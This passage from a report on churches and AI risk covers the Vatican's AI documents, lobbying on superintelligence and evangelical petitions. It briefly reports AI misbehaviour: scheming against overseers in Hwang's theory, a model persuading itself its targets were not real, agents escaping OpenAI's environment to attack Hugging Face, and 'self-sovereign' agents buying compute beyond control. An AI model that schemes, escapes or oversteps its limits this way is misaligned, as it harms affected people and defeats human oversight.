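Benanti is open to the charge too. He has promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 set of guidelines on ethics, transparency and inclusion, and in 2024 he presented an addendum on generative AI in Hiroshima. USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* notes that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed the Call. A company can sign general guidelines without giving up much. The 2025 appeal would require far more, because a company trying to build superintelligence would have to stop until the appeal's conditions were met.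 None of the drafters or early supporters on the published list represents such a company.

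## The campaign to have the Vatican address superintelligence

In the summer of 2025, while Benanti's group was drafting its appeal, an AI researcher named John-Clark Levin set out to persuade the Vatican to take AGI seriously. A Vatican document had already mentioned AGI that January. But Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published in May 2026, contained nothing about AGI or superintelligence, and its account of machine intelligence led some readers to think he considered such systems impossible.

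### AGI in *Antiqua et Nova*

Two Vatican departments wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), and Pope Francis approved it. Only a few of its 117 paragraphs concern AGI or catastrophe. In paragraph 9, the note describes AGI as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It says some people expect AGI to reach superintelligence, while others fear that such possibilities "could one day eclipse the human person". The note mentions AGI again in paragraph 104, as a hypothetical technology that excites some scientists and futurists, before warning against looking to AI for a fulfilment that only God can give.

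*Antiqua et Nova* discusses catastrophic risk in its section on war. In paragraph 101, the authors write that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in this, because the technology might act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and they say the danger "demands serious attention". In paragraph 102, however, they call misuse by people with malicious intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern".

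So the Vatican had acknowledged the possibility of extinction, but paragraph 101 attributes the danger to machines built to kill. It doesn't mention systems built for an ordinary purpose that learn the wrong aim, which worry safety researchers at least as much.

*Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence involves the whole person, while engineers define a machine's intelligence by the tasks it performs. The most useful sentence for Levin's purposes is in footnote 10, which adds that even if a future AGI appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature". This doesn't rule out a machine that performs as well as a person, only one that is the same kind of thing as a person. The main text is less careful. Paragraph 12 denies that AI can think at all, and paragraph 32 says that it cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like a remark about the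 models of early 2025.

### Levin's network

Levin leads research at Kurzweil Technologies, the laboratory of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Soon after Leo's election in May 2025, he went to Rome for a conference on AI ethics at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where he met people who shared his concern. He began recruiting when he got home. By December he had a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers", as Hart reported in *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, an article for The Verge. "AGI-pill" is Silicon Valley slang for convincing people that AGI is possible and may come soon. Levin guessed that so few people belonged to both the Catholic and the AI safety worlds that they could all fit in an elevator.

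The network wanted the Vatican to hold a formal scientific consultation on AGI, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. Pope Francis had done something similar on climate change. Levin said he was not suggesting theological innovations. His request covered only the first premise of the risk argument, that AI may come to surpass people in most cognitive work, so the pope could grant it without deciding whether AGI would be dangerous. Levin himself thought the danger was very severe and perhaps only several years away, so he believed anyone who waited for certainty would act too late.

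He also objected to treating AGI as one topic within AI. He told Hart that this would be like studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny. Earlier in 2025, in Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is focused on AI*, he had worried that an encyclical would deal with AI as it was then and neglect the more powerful systems likely to follow.

Levin returned to Rome that November for the Builders AI Forum, a conference on AI products that serve the church's mission. Its workshops covered healthcare, education and robotics, so he organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside it. More people wanted to come to the dinner than the venue could hold, and the clergy's interest surprised him. A seminar participant offered him a spare place at a group audience with Leo later that week.

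Levin prepared a one-page letter that praised the pope's work on AI, asked for the consultation and offered the help of AGI researchers. But officials merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, so he lost his chance to speak briefly with Leo. He gave the letter to one of the pope's secretaries and didn't expect much of a reply.

Levin said that everyone he spoke to at the Vatican was receptive and that nobody called AGI impossible. Polite interest over dinner is weak evidence that officials were persuaded, and nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Levin. Leo may well have chosen the themes of his encyclical before the letter arrived, since he signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, only half a year after the letter. Levin later explained on a podcast that popes usually work out the main issues of an encyclical with a few trusted theologians and then show drafts to more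 advisers over several months.

### Machine intelligence in the encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) devotes two chapters to Catholic social teaching before he turns to new technology. In paragraph 98, he cautions that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that even its designers understand it only partly because they cultivate these systems more than they build them.

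Most of the critics quote paragraph 99, in which Leo warns against equating machine intelligence with human intelligence. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often surpass people in speed and computational capacity. They have no body, experiences or conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love or responsibility means. They may simulate understanding, but they "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. He describes their learning as a statistical adaptation to data and feedback, which can be very effective but doesn't involve inner growth.

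In paragraph 100 Leo applies this to people who confide in chatbots. He accepts that a machine's words of advice or friendship can be helpful, but warns that they create an illusion of a relationship and may mislead less discerning users. His account of intelligence works well here, because we don't need to forecast AI's abilities to see that a companion that feels nothing isn't a friend, however skilful its conversation.

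Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, was less definite than Leo about whether AI has experiences. At the encyclical's launch on 25 May, he called AI consciousness a serious question that remains open to various interpretations and deserves further study. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, which includes the podcast with Levin, quotes the speech. Levin thought the speech was a huge step for the church and had hoped to find the line about further study in the encyclical. The statement does little for his campaign, though, because the danger doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

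### "Disarming" AI

In paragraph 110 Leo calls on the world to "disarm" AI. By this he means not only keeping it out of weapons but also freeing it from a competitive mentality that drives a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. He also wants people to stop assuming that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He says disarming does not mean rejecting technology "but preventing it from dominating humanity". In a passage on war (paragraph 200), he asks for a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race and protect civilians.

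Leo's phrase about dominating humanity probably expresses a fear that the owners of AI might use it to dominate everyone else, since he next asks for technology free of monopolies and open to debate. On its own, the phrase could be read as a warning about loss of control.

Even if Leo never had superintelligence in mind, ending the race would still reduce the danger from it, because developers who fear losing have a reason to skip precautions. Levin considered the passage very relevant to efforts to bring the United States and China to talks. Other readers could use it to support positions that safety researchers would dislike. Tim Hwang, who runs research at the intersection of Christianity and AI and joined Levin on the podcast, had seen someone use the encyclical to justify open-source AI. Publishing a model breaks a monopoly, but nobody can recall the model once anyone can download it,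 so this form of disarmament would make a loss of control harder to reverse.

ChinaTalk's analyst, a Catholic, was surprised that the arms race got only one paragraph. Laboratories and governments defend their speed by saying that a worse rival will win if they slow down, and Leo doesn't answer that argument. In *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the encyclical, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the proposed international agreement should target the most advanced AI instead. He has a similar complaint about Leo's support for slowing AI down, which he takes to mean slowing its spread through society. A country could keep AI out of its hospitals for years while its laboratories kept building more capable systems.

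### Critics of the omission

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* states the complaint most plainly. The article welcomes what Leo wrote about the race, autonomous weapons and surveillance, but compares the document as a whole to a 2022 AI ethics paper, full of algorithmic bias, water use and data sovereignty. It faults him for offering retraining as a remedy for job losses, because retraining might help with modest unemployment but not with replacement on the scale AI companies are aiming for. It also points out that *Antiqua et Nova* had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk, and that Benanti had gone further. A reader asks in the comments whether the head of an AI laboratory would rather receive an encyclical about water consumption or one demanding that no frontier model ship without independent testing.

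In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström admires the caution in paragraph 98 of the encyclical and would forgive its economics for the sake of an alliance against reckless AI companies. But he finds it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document contains nothing about a misaligned superintelligence, and he thinks the omission implies that the risk is too remote to deserve serious attention.

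Häggström's best guess is that paragraph 99 is the reason. He argues that someone who denies that machines have real intelligence can easily come to assume that they will never be capable enough to challenge humanity. He also sees a tension with paragraph 98, where Leo admits that nobody fully understands how these systems work. Secular critics of AI often say that a language model only predicts the next word, and Häggström replies that a brain is only atoms bumping into one another. He concedes that this reply doesn't work against the pope, who believes people have souls as well as brains, a belief Häggström considers mistaken but coherent.

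Mowshowitz reads paragraph 99 in much the same way. He takes it to imply that AI will always be just a tool, which lets Leo avoid discussing existential risk at all. Christopher Olah of Anthropic spoke at the launch, and Mowshowitz says Olah disagreed with paragraph 99, while Häggström says only that Olah hinted it was wrong.

Their explanation is plausible, but *Antiqua et Nova* also denies that AI can think, and it still says that existential risk demands serious attention. Someone who denies that machines think can therefore warn about the danger, and Leo may have had other reasons for not doing so.

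### Defenders of the encyclical

One possible reason is that encyclicals are supposed to last. Christopher Hale, a Catholic commentator, told Lawfare that Leo hopes this one will stay relevant well into the future. A pope who made predictions about a technology that changes every few months could look foolish within a year or two.

Others defended the encyclical's choice of subject. Sister Susan Francois, of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, said it was about protecting the human person in the age of AI, not AI itself, according to Field in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*. Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, was patient with the encyclical although his employer campaigns against superintelligence. He called it a call to arms more than a set of marching orders. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group that campaigns against the power of large technology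 companies, said she expects elected leaders to deal with AGI and doesn't need the pope to do everything. The National Catholic Register commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* argues that technological culture has so eroded people's understanding of the human person that Leo had to repair that understanding first.

Aaron Fulkerson, who heads a data security company, thought Leo had identified a systemic risk to humanity that does not require AGI. If every industry comes to depend on one or two AI laboratories, a single failure could spread everywhere, much as a fault at the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines around the world. This would be a catastrophe of a kind, and it could happen without any machine pursuing its own aims.

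These are good reasons for Leo to spend most of his time on labour, truth and war, but they don't explain why he didn't include a paragraph on AGI. He wrote several on transhumanism and on the merging of people with machines, which are at least as speculative. The argument that the document has to last can also favour the critics, since a document written for generations of readers should prepare them for what may arrive within the first generation. Another reader who commented on Transformer's article gave a better defence, arguing that nobody knows whether AI progress will level off, and that a pope who warned of dangers many people consider exaggerated might do more harm than good. But Leo could have met that worry as his predecessor's officials did, by reporting that serious researchers disagree.

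### The dispute over "understand"

A non-Catholic contributor to Christians for Impact's report on AI risk has also reviewed the encyclical. The reviewer accepts its theology, including the claim that AI doesn't bear the image of God, but objects that Leo comes so close to treating this as a lack of ability that readers could easily conclude AI will never match people at cognitive work. The reviewer isn't sure whether Leo intended that conclusion.

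Levin thinks he didn't. On the podcast he said that Leo uses "imitate", "simulate" and "understand" almost as theological terms of art, with assumptions about having a soul that the words don't carry in ordinary speech. Levin believes that Leo is right about today's models in that narrow sense, but that an average person who hears that AI cannot understand will infer that "AI can't do dangerous things that in humans require deep understanding".

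That inference is usually sound for people, since a student who doesn't understand chemistry can't design a new nerve agent. But a machine may get the right answer without understanding it, as a calculator does. Leo says the machine doesn't understand because it lacks an affective, relational and spiritual perspective, but getting the chemistry right doesn't require that perspective.

Levin's fear about average readers looks reasonable, given that Häggström and Mowshowitz, who know the subject well, both connected the passage with limits on what AI can do.

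Hwang agrees with Levin about what Leo meant, and thinks the language is the problem. He distinguishes lower-case understanding, which many things can have, from upper-case Understanding, which Christians define as something only humans do. Leo denies that AI has the second kind, but Hwang says readers "snap to capability". Hwang makes a similar distinction about Anthropic's research on emotions. A model may contain representations of emotional concepts that make it behave in a very human way, but that leaves open whether it feels anything.

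If upper-case understanding is by definition a human act, then no discovery about AI could show that a machine has it, and denying that machines have it gives no information about what they can do. Dean Ball, a policy analyst in Washington, called the encyclical's treatment of AI cognition "a punt of the highest order". ChinaTalk's analyst replied that it was a clear position, which follows from the church's belief about the human person. That reply is fair, but the position is about persons, and Ball wanted guidance on living with machines that outthink them.

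Hwang recommends Thomas Aquinas to anyone confused by this. Aquinas used the word "species" for the form through which a knower takes in the thing it knows. Hwang likes the idea because, as he reads it, several kinds of soul share such forms, which lets a thinker "decouple ensoulment from capability".

Aquinas only partly supports him. Aquinas taught that a sheep, which has no rational soul, perceives a wolf as an enemy and runs, so a creature can respond well to danger without reason. But he also taught that only an immaterial intellect can grasp universal ideas, and the strongest religious argument against machine intelligence, which James Ross revived, starts from that claim. Someone who reads Aquinas for support could end up more convinced that machine intelligence is limited.

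Another passage in Aquinas suits Hwang better. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he discusses a hound that chases a stag to a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas answers that things without reason, such as an arrow or a clock, can still move in a reasonable way because a rational being made or directed them. A believer could explain a very capable AI system in the same way without mentioning a soul.

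The arrow goes where the archer aims it, but an AI system may pursue an aim that nobody chose. Leo himself writes that developers don't design these systems in every detail. A believer who explains a machine's skill this way should not assume that the skill will serve its maker's purpose.

The theological reading also doesn't cover everything in paragraph 99. It fits joy, friendship and responsibility, which belong to a person's inner or moral life and which no benchmark will ever measure. But when Leo writes that machines imitate "certain functions" and surpass people in speed and computational capacity, he is describing performance, and new results can prove such a description wrong. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, speed doesn't adequately describe what it has done. Levin and Hwang are probably right about what Leo meant, but his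 wording gives the other reading some support. A sentence like footnote 10 of *Antiqua et Nova* would have prevented most of the confusion.

### Hwang's case for a Vatican laboratory

Hwang, of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence, wants Christians to do technical research on AI as well as write about it. He contends that researchers make the important decisions when they choose a chatbot's data and training, before people argue over what it should say. He would like the Vatican to buy computing power, open its own alignment laboratory and publish results that compete with Anthropic's. The work needn't be expensive, since his own research examines the internal representations of a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He has also proposed a technical seminar for researchers of several faiths, after meeting a man trying to organise Muslims with experience in machine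 learning.

Hwang's own theory concerns scheming, in which an AI system works covertly against the people in charge of it. He suggests that fixed rules may suit simple models, but that a more intelligent model can reason its way around any rule. The only safe model would then be one with a sense of the good it is trying to achieve, which is closer to virtue ethics than to a list of commands. Levin thinks Anthropic validated the Christian approach when it arrived, through trial and error, at something like virtue ethics for Claude.

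Hwang admits that he is still looking for a way to test the theory. One difficulty is that a model clever enough to argue its way past a rule might also conclude that a bad act is virtuous, much as Mythos 5 concluded that its targets were not real. And virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle, so its success with Claude would be fairly weak evidence for Christianity in particular.

Hwang believes that machines lack upper-case Understanding, but he is not complacent about them. He treats misalignment as a practical problem that Christians could help solve.

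### From the encyclical to late 2026

On 16 May 2026, the day after he signed the encyclical, Leo approved a Vatican commission on AI. *Pope Leo launches an AI commission* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it brings together seven Vatican bodies to share information about their AI projects and set policies for the Holy See's own use of AI. Levin had asked instead for a consultation of outside scientists to examine AGI, but the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, one of the two bodies he had hoped would host it, has a seat on the commission. Hwang expects the commission to matter more than the encyclical's wording, because it will show how much staff and effort the church is willing to commit.

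Two months later the Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War for two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Participants signed a declaration in Rome on 16 July. According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), about 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, and the organisers presented the meeting as a result of Leo's encyclical. Brian Schmidt, a laureate in physics, said that he might reach a million people but the pope could reach two billion, which was the same argument Levin had made for lobbying the Vatican.

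The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), takes up Leo's language of disarmament. Its signers want to disarm both the nuclear race and the AI race, which they call "equally dangerous" (reproduced in Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026). They also demand a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

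The signers fear that AI will leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis and help attackers disable vital infrastructure, and that false information will destroy the trust on which restraint depends. Any of these could cause mass death even if no machine escaped human control. The declaration is therefore good evidence that participants in a Vatican-hosted gathering accept that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but much weaker evidence that the church now shares Levin's worry about AGI.

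Some Catholic experts went further in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard built a chatbot trained on church teaching, called their warnings "reasonable" and "overdue", according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. Brian Green, the Santa Clara ethicist who had advised Anthropic, said the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgement.

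Both had sounded different a year earlier. Sanders told Religion News Service in 2025 that a pope who appealed for a halt would "just be wasting his time", and Green thought the church should speed up its moral reflection but not use its authority to slow AI's development. They were discussing an appeal from the pope then and one from the companies in 2026, so neither has exactly reversed himself. Sanders had doubted that a papal appeal would work because he expected the rivalry between the United States and China to defeat any pause. That obstacle remained in 2026. On 22 September, the day before the article appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and planned "to encourage it, not rein it in".

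## The evangelical letter to President Trump and the call to prohibit superintelligence

The Rev. Johnnie Moore and the Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, two of Trump's evangelical supporters, sent him an open letter on 21 May 2025, sixteen months before that speech. They asked him to win the AI race without building machines that nobody could control. That October, Moore also signed a much blunter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the secular non-profit that had organised the 2023 pause letter, promoted the evangelical letter and organised the October statement.

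### Fast tools and uncontrollable machines

Moore is president of the Congress of Christian Leaders and the founder of a public relations firm. Rodriguez is president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Moore served on the evangelical board of Trump's first presidential campaign and that Rodriguez spoke at the 2017 inauguration. Fox News reported that 18 pastors and faith leaders had signed the letter. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 32 names, including the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters and Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. Five of the 32 hold posts in Rodriguez's organisation.

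The signers describe themselves as pro-science and say they don't want the AI revolution to slow down. They tell Trump that America must win the AI race and that "there is no alternative". They want America to move quickly on AI tools that can treat illness and deal with everyday difficulties, but to stay away from "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

On this account, a program that reads medical scans better than any radiologist would be a tool, because it does one job when a doctor asks it to. The danger comes from machines that outthink people and act on their own. This distinction makes it much easier for technology enthusiasts to accept that people might lose control of AI. They can worry about one kind of machine and still want all the others as soon as possible, without thinking that AI in general is bad or that America should fall behind.

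The letter accepts that machines may one day surpass human capabilities and that nobody may be able to control them. It doesn't explain why a machine would pursue aims its makers did not intend. As evidence of danger, it cites warnings from hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has suggested that AI might end the world.

The letter contains little theology. The signers write that creating an intelligence greater than our own raises profound theological questions, but they don't name the questions or mention the soul or the image of God. Their most definite religious claim, which they give Trump as a reason to act, is that Divine Providence has made him the world's leader, in part to guide AI. They also tell him that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from Esther that Christians for Impact also used for its conference.

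One weakness of the limit they propose is that the phrase "that nobody knows how to control" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody knows how to control any smarter-than-human machine, so nobody should build one. It could also mean that only the uncontrollable ones are prohibited, and then a company could exempt itself by announcing that it knew how to control its own.

The other concerns the race with China to reach AGI first, an idea Perrigo writes that Trump had embraced. If this is the race the signers say America must win, they are urging the president to hurry towards something very close to what they say nobody should build. They avoid the contradiction only if they mean a race to build the best tools. Even then, they propose no treaty or inspections to stop a rival from building the kind of machine they oppose.

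The letter suggests that Trump convene an advisory council, or use an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Believers and ethicists would take part, but the government would not have to follow their advice.

The line has also become harder to apply since 2025, because companies now sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the agents that compromised Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's environment. They were autonomous and, for a time, out of control, but they were not smarter than people at everything, so a rule that applied only to smarter-than-human machines might have permitted them.

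### A prohibition with two conditions

The October text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers demand only a ban on developing superintelligence, which would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and keep control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". These conditions closely follow those in the Rome appeal of six weeks earlier, which the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had helped draft.

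A short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition concerns only performance, and the text leaves open whether such a system would be conscious or have a soul. The introduction also lists concerns that superintelligence has raised, including economic obsolescence, losses of freedom, dignity and control, and possible human extinction.

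*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, names two evangelical signers, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, who is president of the National Association of Evangelicals. It also names Paolo Benanti, who made an almost identical demand of his own. The institute's website now dates the release to the March after the launch.

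The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety soon afterwards counted over 50,000. In his Patheos article of 12 November 2025, Peters put the total at more than 91,000, but a copy of the statement's website from July 2026 shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Unless the institute has removed names, one of the last two totals is wrong.

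The institute also released a poll of American adults in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides these respondents into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only the second group roughly agrees with the statement, which would allow superintelligence once its conditions were met. A majority called extinction and loss of control very good reasons not to develop superhuman AI.

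In the same poll, 73% favoured robust regulation and 5% favoured the unregulated status quo. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone with no opinion as an opponent of the race.

The signers interpret the text differently. Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary. If creating them is immoral in itself, agreement among scientists and voters would not make it right, so Moore signed something weaker than he believes. Kim objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters" and wanted people to use AI to relieve suffering. Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster, told Blaze Media that "we are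 summoning the demon", but said the fundamental question was whether technology executives or the American people run the country.

A sincere signer must believe that superintelligence is plausible enough to be worth prohibiting and that nobody has yet shown it to be safe. The signatures of Moore, Kim and Benanti are therefore useful evidence that they accept the premise about capability, but much weaker evidence of their views on the other premises.

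### The joint statement in Rome

Moore and Kim also signed a longer text that does base its argument on the image of God. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the American Security Foundation hosted the signing in Rome on 23 October 2025, the day after the institute released its own statement. Other signers included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Rabbi David Bashevkin, the Israeli scholar Micah Goodman, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, an organisation concerned with science and Christian faith.

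The signers believe that God formed all people in his image and likeness, and that people therefore have inherent dignity, fundamental rights and a responsibility to care for the world. They ask for AI that is accurate, transparent, private and secure, and that serves human dignity and the common good. Much of the text concerns systems already in use. The signers object to biased systems that worsen inequality and authoritative ones that override people's judgement, and they reject AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners or religious authorities.

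Near the end, they draw a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". They add that AI can truly serve humanity only by remaining a tool.

The red line and the sentence about tools set different standards. A superintelligence might be safe, controllable and popular, and still do so much of the world's governing that nobody would call it a tool. The red line would permit such a system, even though the sentence about tools rules it out. The doctrine fits the sentence about tools better, because if God gave people responsibility for the earth, they may not be entitled to give it away, even if a large majority agrees. Secular signers of the October statement could accept public consent as the final test, but a believer who holds the functional reading of the image of God has a reason not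 to.

Christian Daily reports that Torjesen explained why she signed by citing the commands to love our neighbour and protect the vulnerable, and the duty to care for creation. Her examples are chatbots that give biased answers, facial recognition that helps governments find and harm minorities, and weapons that fight without human direction, which she wants banned worldwide. Her reported explanation doesn't mention superintelligence.

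### The institute's religious programme

The Future of Life Institute has worked with religious groups since at least 2024. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* estimates that 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, and says their views are largely absent from strategic decisions about AI. William Jones, who leads the programme, has extended it beyond American evangelicals. He helped organise a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja in November 2024, and led discussions for 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi in July 2025. The programme has also published essays by writers from several faiths. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a small gathering that the programme convened in Washington in June 2026 about the pope's encyclical.

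The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* also offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying. Every applicant had to name moral red lines for AI. The institute said each group could choose its own, but it gave the evangelical letter's sentence about tools and uncontrollable machines as an example and referred applicants to the institute's position on AI.

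The institute lists 16 projects that won grants. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, will discuss AI in a podcast and in training for ministry leaders. Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the dangers of AI companions and similar systems. Another grant goes to a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, almost certainly the World Council of Churches, to set its own red lines and try to influence international rules on advanced AI.

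An earlier grant supports work by AI and Faith, which brings religious thinkers into debates about AI ethics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes plans for lessons, discussion guides and short videos. The first users will be non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The partners also plan a website that points congregations to public consultations on AI policy.

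### The charge of recruitment

A sceptic could conclude that a secular campaign recruited believers to repeat its message, and much of the record supports this. According to Perrigo, representatives of the institute shared the evangelical letter with journalists. The institute also hosts the text. Moore launched the letter at a conference where he and Tegmark sat on a panel that Jones moderated. Seven months earlier, at a forum in the Vatican, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to distinguish clearly between AI tools that help humanity and a "digital god" that people could lose control of, and the letter makes nearly the same distinction.

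The Rome statement defines superintelligence as AI that "can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks", which is almost exactly the definition in the institute's launch release from the day before. Moore's comment in that release repeats the letter's sentence about tools almost word for word, so it can't count as an independent statement of his views.

An effective altruism website lists the grants in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges* under "Building effective altruism" as well as AI safety. This looks bad, but it may only be a category on a job board. Arab Times (2026) reports that Brian Boyd, the institute's liaison to American religious groups, said there is "some aspect of PR" in AI companies' approaches to faith leaders, and his critics could say the same of the institute's.

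Other evidence doesn't fit the charge. The institute blames the present danger on a corporate race, and its grants are for projects that tackle the AGI race, so it is unlikely to have wanted a letter to Trump to include the claim that America must win. That passage, like the praise of Trump, sounds much more like Moore and Rodriguez addressing a president they supported.

Christians were also worrying about AI before the religious programme began. In Christianity Today (2019), Russell Moore (not to be confused with Johnnie Moore), then head of the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. Southern Baptists later adopted a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment". According to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, this is believed to be the first statement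 on AI ethics from a major denomination. Russell Moore appealed to the dignity of people made in God's image, and the resolution stated that God alone has the power to create life, but neither warned about machines escaping control.

Peters is a better test because he has written about his reasons at length. In his Patheos article, he says he thought the letter "fairly well-worded" and decided to co-sign it. He interprets it as a request for government guardrails before a Frankenstein monster gets loose. He had been writing about superintelligence since 2022, mainly to dispute transhumanists' hopes for it, so he came to the subject on his own. Torjesen, by contrast, gives good Christian reasons for signing, but none that leads to the red line on superintelligence.

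The institute probably supplied the distinction between tools and uncontrollable machines, and it certainly supplied publicity. The signers may still be sincere, but the institute's role limits what their signatures prove. A pastor who believes in the danger because AI researchers have warned of it adds political weight to the warning, but no new evidence that the researchers are right. His signature does show that his theology didn't keep him from believing them.

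### Russell Moore on the companies' warnings

Russell Moore moved closer to the risk argument on 16 September 2026, this time in a column rather than a petition. He now writes for Christianity Today and is one of Trump's best-known evangelical critics. The summary of *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026) says that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares.

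The title addresses a real obstacle, which is that many Christians dislike the people who run AI companies and may dismiss their warnings as a result. Some of those people have talked about building a god or replacing humanity. Even if they are arrogant, they can be right about the danger of their own products, and they have usually seen more of those products than their critics have.

He may also exaggerate, because a product that might take over the world can attract investors. The warnings of that month deserve more trust than most because some of them involved a sacrifice. Axios reported a week before the column that OpenAI had paused parts of its development of new models after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause delayed the company's own products. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly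 scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who had complained about the encyclical's treatment of AI cognition and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control, though publishing that scenario required no sacrifice from OpenAI.

Russell Moore came to this subject through the question of what makes humans unique. In his newsletter *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* (2025), he recalls setting an exam nearly 20 years earlier, long before the Future of Life Institute existed, in which his Christian ethics students at Southern Seminary had to deal with AI. He also argues that the age of AI requires Christians to rethink how they talk about the image of God.

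As late as May 2026, in Christianity Today's *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, he agreed with the pope that people becoming more like machines was a greater danger than AI becoming too humanlike. That view is compatible with fearing that machines will escape control, so he could take this risk seriously by September without changing his theology. The news probably prompted him to do so, since AI agents had attacked real targets that summer and company leaders had begun asking for a slowdown.

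### Churches and Washington

By the summer of 2026, few churches had taken as strong a position on AI as their best-known members. The Southern Baptist Convention, to which Moore once belonged, adopted 11 resolutions that June. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists none on the risks of AI. The closest resolution states that digital tools cannot replace a church that meets in person.

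The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) approved its first social policy on AI, *The Algorithm and the Almighty*, at its 2026 General Assembly. *GA 227 At A Glance* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the guardrails on generative AI in ministry were strengthened during the debate. In Canada, Anglican leaders discussed their church's own use of AI and voted on 14 June for a working group to plan a task force on AI ethics (Frankling, 2026, *Task force to consider church AI policy*). The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America had already begun to prepare resources for its congregations. Its director for theological ethics, Robert Willer, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution (Episcopal News Service, 2025, *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference*).

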